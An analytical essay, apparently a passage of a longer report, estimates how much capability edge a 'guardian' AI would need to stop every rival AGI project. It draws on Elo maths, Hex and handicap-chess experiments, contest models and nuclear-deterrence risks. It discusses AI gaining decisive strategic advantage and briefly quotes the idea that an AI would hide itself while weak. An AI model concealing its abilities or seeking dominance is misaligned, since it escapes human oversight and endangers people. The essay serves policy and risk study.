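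Turchin and colleagues suggested that a narrow AI might be able to plan a nuclear strike that would probably bring no retaliation. That is much less demanding than ruling out retaliation, and it could still lead to a catastrophe that the guardian was supposed to prevent. Even a strongly superhuman AI might be unable to rule out retaliation. Barnett and Scher list several ways an American attempt to dominate the world with AI could go wrong, and one is that the superintelligence cannot break nuclear deterrence.

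A guardian could avoid a nuclear response by keeping its actions below the level that would provoke one, as the sabotage of North Korea's programme did. It would then have to judge correctly how much each government would tolerate, using evidence that governments try hard to conceal. It could also act with the consent of the nuclear powers, and then it wouldn't need to overcome their weapons.

The greatest danger may come before the guardian is finished. Katzke and Futerman argue that an opponent who expected an AI to remove its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to attack first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. They see only three ways a state could build such an AI without a serious risk of this: its opponents might not realise what the AI could do, the project might stay secret, or the opponents might believe they could win the race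 themselves. They consider secrecy likely to be impossible for a project of the necessary size, and an opponent who thinks it can win is by definition close behind. An unfinished guardian can't defend anyone, so until it was ready its makers would have to rely on the weapons, alliances and diplomacy they already had.

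## Estimating the required margin

A guardian AI succeeds only if it stops every rival project, so its error rate must fall as the number of projects grows. If it misses each project with probability m, independently of the others, its chance of stopping all n projects is (1 − m)ⁿ. Suppose 50 projects start each year for ten years and the guardian's makers want a 95% chance of stopping all 500. The probability of missing any given project can then be at most about 1 in 9,750. With five projects in total, the limit is about 1 in 98. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many projects there would be.

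The Elo rating, which chess organisations use to rank players, converts odds like these into a gap in skill. If one player's odds of beating another are R to 1, the gap between their ratings is 400 × log₁₀(R). Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to a gap of 400 points, and odds of 100 to 1 to a gap of 800. If stopping a project were a single contest, the guardian would need a lead of about 1,600 points against 500 projects and about 800 against five. For comparison, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur, reports a rating of roughly 1,100, which is about 1,750 points below the 2,853 listed there for the world's top player, Magnus Carlsen.

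A guardian that gets several attempts at each project needs a much smaller gap. With five independent chances to catch each of the 500 projects, each attempt can have a 16% chance of failing, which requires a gap of about 290 points. Changing other assumptions also shifts the answer by hundreds of points.

| Assumptions | Tolerable chance of a miss in each contest | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5 projects, one contest each, 95% chance of stopping all | 1 in 98 | 800 |
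| 500 projects, one contest each, 95% chance | 1 in 9,750 | 1,600 |
| 500 projects, one contest each, 50% chance | 1 in 720 | 1,140 |
| 500 projects, 95% chance, all but ten of them 400 points weaker than those ten | 1 in 1,150 for the ten | 1,220 |
| 500 projects, 95% chance, five independent contests each | 1 in 6 | 290 |

### What breaks the calculation

Rivals may learn how the guardian works from each project it stops, so its chance of missing one could rise over time. Suppose that chance starts at 1 in 9,750 and doubles every year. By the tenth year the guardian misses about one project in 19, and its chance of stopping all 500 is about 0.5%, compared with 95% if the miss rate had stayed constant. To get back to 95%, it would have to start with a miss rate of about one in a million, a gap of 2,400 points. A guardian that improved as fast as its rivals learned could avoid this, but one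 with a cap on its ability might not.

The 290-point figure depends on the five chances being independent. If each project independently has a 1 in 200 chance of using a disguise that all five checks miss, the guardian has at most an 8% chance of stopping all 500, however good the checks are against the other projects.

Shared causes can also make the calculation too pessimistic. A guardian might either work perfectly or have a hidden flaw that lets every project through. If the chance of a flaw is 5%, the guardian has a 95% chance of stopping all 500 projects, even though its chance of missing any particular one is 1 in 20. If misses were independent, that chance would have to be 1 in 9,750. With a shared flaw, the number of rivals hardly matters, and the estimate depends on how well the guardian's makers tested it.

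Some projects may finish before the guardian has used all its attempts. Suppose it makes one attempt a month and 25 of the 500 projects finish after two months. The guardian has about a 2.5% chance of missing each of those 25, and its chance of stopping every project falls to about 50%. Most of the danger would come from those 25, so an estimate based on a typical project would be badly wrong.

### Skill and computing power in games

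Experiments with game-playing AIs provide the clearest evidence of what it would take to build a guardian with a given Elo lead over its rivals, which the Elo gap itself does not measure. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. The models learned by playing themselves, using AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones then ran about 700 million matches between them. Until a model approached perfect play, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's computing power won about two-thirds of the time.

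Paul Christiano pointed out to Jones that a simple game gives the same result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent has the highest number two-thirds of the time. Jones suggested that Hex might work similarly, with each player choosing from a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its computing power and the better strategy winning, but he didn't claim to have shown this.

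*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) proves a general version of this. If someone makes n independent attempts at a task and keeps the best, and a rival does the same with m attempts of equal quality, the Elo gap between them is 400 × log₁₀(n/m). Ten times as many attempts are worth exactly 400 points, whatever the task. By this rule, a guardian no cleverer than its rivals would need about 9,750 times as many attempts to stop 500 projects with one chance at each, but only about five times as many with five chances at each. At the rate Jones measured in Hex, the multiples would be about 1,600 and four.

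If the computing power of both the guardian and its rivals doubles every four months, the Hex multiples correspond to leads of about 42 months for a guardian with one chance and 8 months for a guardian with five. If present leads are around six months, they are almost long enough for a guardian with five chances but years too short for one with a single chance. However, stopping a hidden AI project may be nothing like playing Hex.

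Later studies of other games found the same pattern, with limits. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found that ratings in Connect Four and Pentago rose steadily with the logarithm of a model's size, then flattened as play approached perfection. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports at least partly similar curves for checkers and Oware, an African board game. A guardian's advantage could flatten in the same way. If there were something like perfect play in hiding a project, a rival that reached it would have the best possible chance of staying hidden, and making the guardian more capable wouldn't help.

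Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) explain in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that a player's rating can keep rising while its win rate against a fixed opponent barely changes, because its relative strength may grow without limit but its win rate can't exceed 100%. Chess engines are still improving, yet a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. Fogelson and colleagues expect developers on small budgets to eventually catch up with the leaders on jobs with a fixed level of difficulty. If building a dangerous AGI is such a job, the number of rivals will grow and the guardian's tolerable miss rate will shrink.

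Their work also shows that an estimate depends heavily on the kind of error it assumes. From the usual relationship between training and a language model's mistakes, they calculate that halving the error rate on a fixed task takes roughly 90 times as much computing power. At that rate, cutting a miss rate from 1 in 98 to 1 in 9,750 would take about ten trillion times as much. In Hex, the same improvement takes about 40 times as much. The first figure applies to a model that works alone and gets one try, and the second to a player whose opponent also makes mistakes. A guardian's job probably includes both kinds of work, and better algorithms or repeated checks could greatly reduce the computing power needed for the first. Even so, the two figures are too far apart for their average to be a useful estimate.

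Current AI agents also gain less from long efforts than a simple extrapolation suggests. Liu and colleagues gave four agent systems up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as speeding up a program. At first, some of the agents improved faster than they would have by making independent attempts. By the largest budgets, all of them were improving more slowly than that in the pooled results. In one programming contest, the ten best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that people keep learning about a problem in a way that agents don't yet.

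A guardian could have the same weakness against a rival's staff over several months. One remedy is to start again in a new session. On one packing puzzle, three separate sessions scored 264 points more than one long session that used the same total number of tokens. Ten short sessions did worse than three, so the best number of attempts depends on the task and the system.

### Games at material odds

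All these experiments gave both players equal positions. A guardian and its rivals would start with different amounts of money, equipment and legal authority, as in a chess game where one side starts with fewer pieces.

titotal tried this against Stockfish, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3,549. From the usual starting position, Elo gives titotal about one chance in 1.3 million. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won half of the four games. Without a rook, it won about 20 in a row before titotal managed a draw, and titotal needed about 30 more games to win one. A gap of about 2,450 points, well above the 1,600 in the calculation, was therefore worth about two bishops in this tiny sample.

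Specialized training has let chess engines overcome larger handicaps. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), even the best engines couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2,000 when starting a piece down until developers began training special versions for it in 2023. More calculation helps these versions only up to a point. Beyond it, they start to play like the strongest ordinary engines, which are worse at handicap chess. Ordinary engines choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply, whereas handicap engines choose moves that people tend to answer badly.

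In November 2025, one of these engines, a version of the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, played 31 games without a rook against people with an average rating of 2,166. The people had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the engine won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, and estimates that an engine without two knights would be an even match for an established adult player rated about 2,000. titotal, rated 1,100, was an even match for Stockfish at a similar handicap. The samples are small and the conditions differed, but the comparison suggests that training an engine for a particular contest can add hundreds of points of strength that its ordinary rating doesn't show.

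Time to think mattered too. Against leading grandmasters with only a few minutes each, the same engine performed at 2,909 without a rook, compared with 2,321 in the long games. Leela Chess Zero's writer estimates that the extra time helped the human players by about 600 points. A rival that can prepare in secret for months has the same benefit, but a guardian that acts before its rivals know it exists would deny them that time.

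The value of extra resources also depends on who has them. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, thinks an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level, but only about 600 to one rated 1,800 and very little to a young child. Similarly, an extra billion dollars of chips would probably help a leading laboratory much more than a group that had never trained a large model.

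A weaker player can also get help from a stronger one. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) describes simulations in which a player rated about 1,500 takes moves from a much stronger engine at well-chosen moments. In one scheme, the player's average score against an equal opponent rose from 0.51 to 0.71, equivalent to a gain of about 150 rating points. The estimate for human players is lower, at 0.63. A rival with occasional access to a stolen model could narrow the gap in the same way without building a model as good as the guardian.

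These results show that a large enough material advantage can beat a vastly more skilled opponent, but people without special knowledge of handicap chess would probably misjudge how large it must be. Chess also leaves out much of what would matter most in a real conflict. titotal notes that secrets, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. A reader added that an AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak. But titotal also notes that a rogue AI might depend on people for electricity and computers, and so might a guardian if governments turned against it.

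### Why real conflict has no agreed rating

Chess ratings are meaningful because players play many games under the same rules. Elo also assumes that skill is transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Jones notes that ratings are uninformative in a game like rock-paper-scissors. A guardian might be excellent against rivals who rely on large data centres and helpless against those who use thousands of small ones, and a single rating would not show this difference.

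Economists and military theorists use formulas called contest success functions to calculate each side's chance of winning from both sides' resources. In a common version, a side with R times its opponent's resources has R^γ to 1 odds of winning. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) explains that researchers have called γ the "technology parameter" and that it is higher in conventional war than in guerrilla war. When γ is 1, the formula matches Christiano's game of random numbers. To get odds of 9,750 to 1, a guardian would need 9,750 times its rival's resources if γ is 1, about 21 times if γ is 3, and about 95 million times if γ is 0.5. Finding hidden projects probably resembles guerrilla war more than conventional war, so extra resources may improve the guardian's odds relatively little.

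The choice of formula matters even for a small battle. With γ equal to 1, twelve fighters have a 55% chance of beating ten. In Lanchester's square law, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019) adds chance to this law, and the twelve then win about 77% of the time. The two extra fighters are worth about 30 Elo points in the first model and 210 in the second.

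History doesn't show which formula is right. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the standard measure of relative military power was barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of military disputes between states. They used machine learning to build a much better measure from the same data, so the outcomes aren't pure luck. But none of these disputes involved a superhuman AI. The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, summarises an argument by the political scientist Stephen Biddle. Biddle thought the rival ways of predicting military outcomes were all plausible, but that nobody had proved any of them empirically. Nobody had found data to support Lanchester's theory or the rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength.

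A rating for guardians would be harder still to establish. If a guardian faced twenty real projects and stopped them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate was below 1 in 9,750, it would need to stop about 29,000 in a row. Its makers could run that many simulations, but then the estimate would depend on the simulated rivals being as inventive as real ones.

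### Thresholds, expert judgement and specific plans

Developers' safety frameworks use capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, rather than ratings. Testing a system against a threshold is much easier than running a contest between a guardian and a rival, and it can rule out a system that lacks an essential skill.

Passing a capability threshold doesn't show how reliably a system would succeed against someone trying to stop it. Fogelson and colleagues separate dangers that depend on a model reaching a fixed level from quantities that keep growing or depend on the opponent. Reliably guiding a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon is an example of the first. The number of targets an attacker can reach and how well it adapts to defenders are examples of the second. A threshold test is therefore better suited to a guardian that only reads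 a data centre's records than to one that has to break into a defended network.

A more relevant threshold might be "strategically superhuman", a term from the essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal*. It describes an AI agent that is better than the best groups of people at taking strategic action in the real world, which includes predicting people, building coalitions and adjusting plans that last for years. The essay is about when AI could endanger humanity, but a guardian acting alone would need many of the same skills. The essay acknowledges that the term is as vague as "AGI". A reader objected that the threshold rises as better AI tools make groups of people better at strategy. This matters for a guardian because its opponents would have those tools.

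Another method is to ask experts, as Bensinger and his colleague in effect did when they guessed how long teams of von Neumanns would need to develop nanotechnology. People can judge things that no test covers, but they are bad at telling very small probabilities apart. Suppose one expert thinks a guardian would stop 99% of projects and another thinks 99.9%. Their estimates differ by less than one percentage point, but the first implies a 0.7% chance of stopping all 500 projects and the second a 61% chance.

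The result also depends on how their answers are combined. The average of 0.7% and 61% is about 31%, but averaging the two success rates first gives 99.45%, which implies a chance of only 6%. Experts would do better estimating things they have some experience of, such as how long inspectors take to find a hidden site, how often two kinds of inspection miss the same site, and how quickly a project could finish. Someone else could then do the multiplication. The answers would still depend on guesses about AIs that don't exist yet.

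Barnett and Scher's research agenda considers a project run by the American government to gain control over AI development worldwide, a plan they advise against. They leave open what level of intelligence the project's AI would need to gain a decisive strategic advantage, how quickly the project could gain that advantage, and whether other countries could retaliate. They think it may be much safer to aim at one specific strategic ability than to build a superintelligence and then look for a way to use it, because a specific aim might let the project keep its AIs less intelligent.

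The project would first choose a plan, such as cyberattacks or a credible demonstration of power, and then work out what each step requires. Barnett and Scher suggest that AIs able to replace ordinary workers might give their owner a large economic advantage without becoming more capable, and that the owner might turn this into stable control. It is unclear whether that would stop a hidden project, because a rich country can still fail to find one. Barnett and Scher list the size of the risk from secret projects as another open question.

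Starting from a plan gives the most useful estimates, because each step suggests something to test. For instance, inspectors could search for dummy data centres that another team has hidden, and the hiding team could learn from each attempt. This would measure the chance of a miss and how fast it rises as the hiding team learns, two of the quantities that most affect the calculation. But every plan has some steps that nobody can rehearse, including the reaction of a nuclear-armed state, so the estimate for the whole plan can't be more certain than the estimate for those steps.
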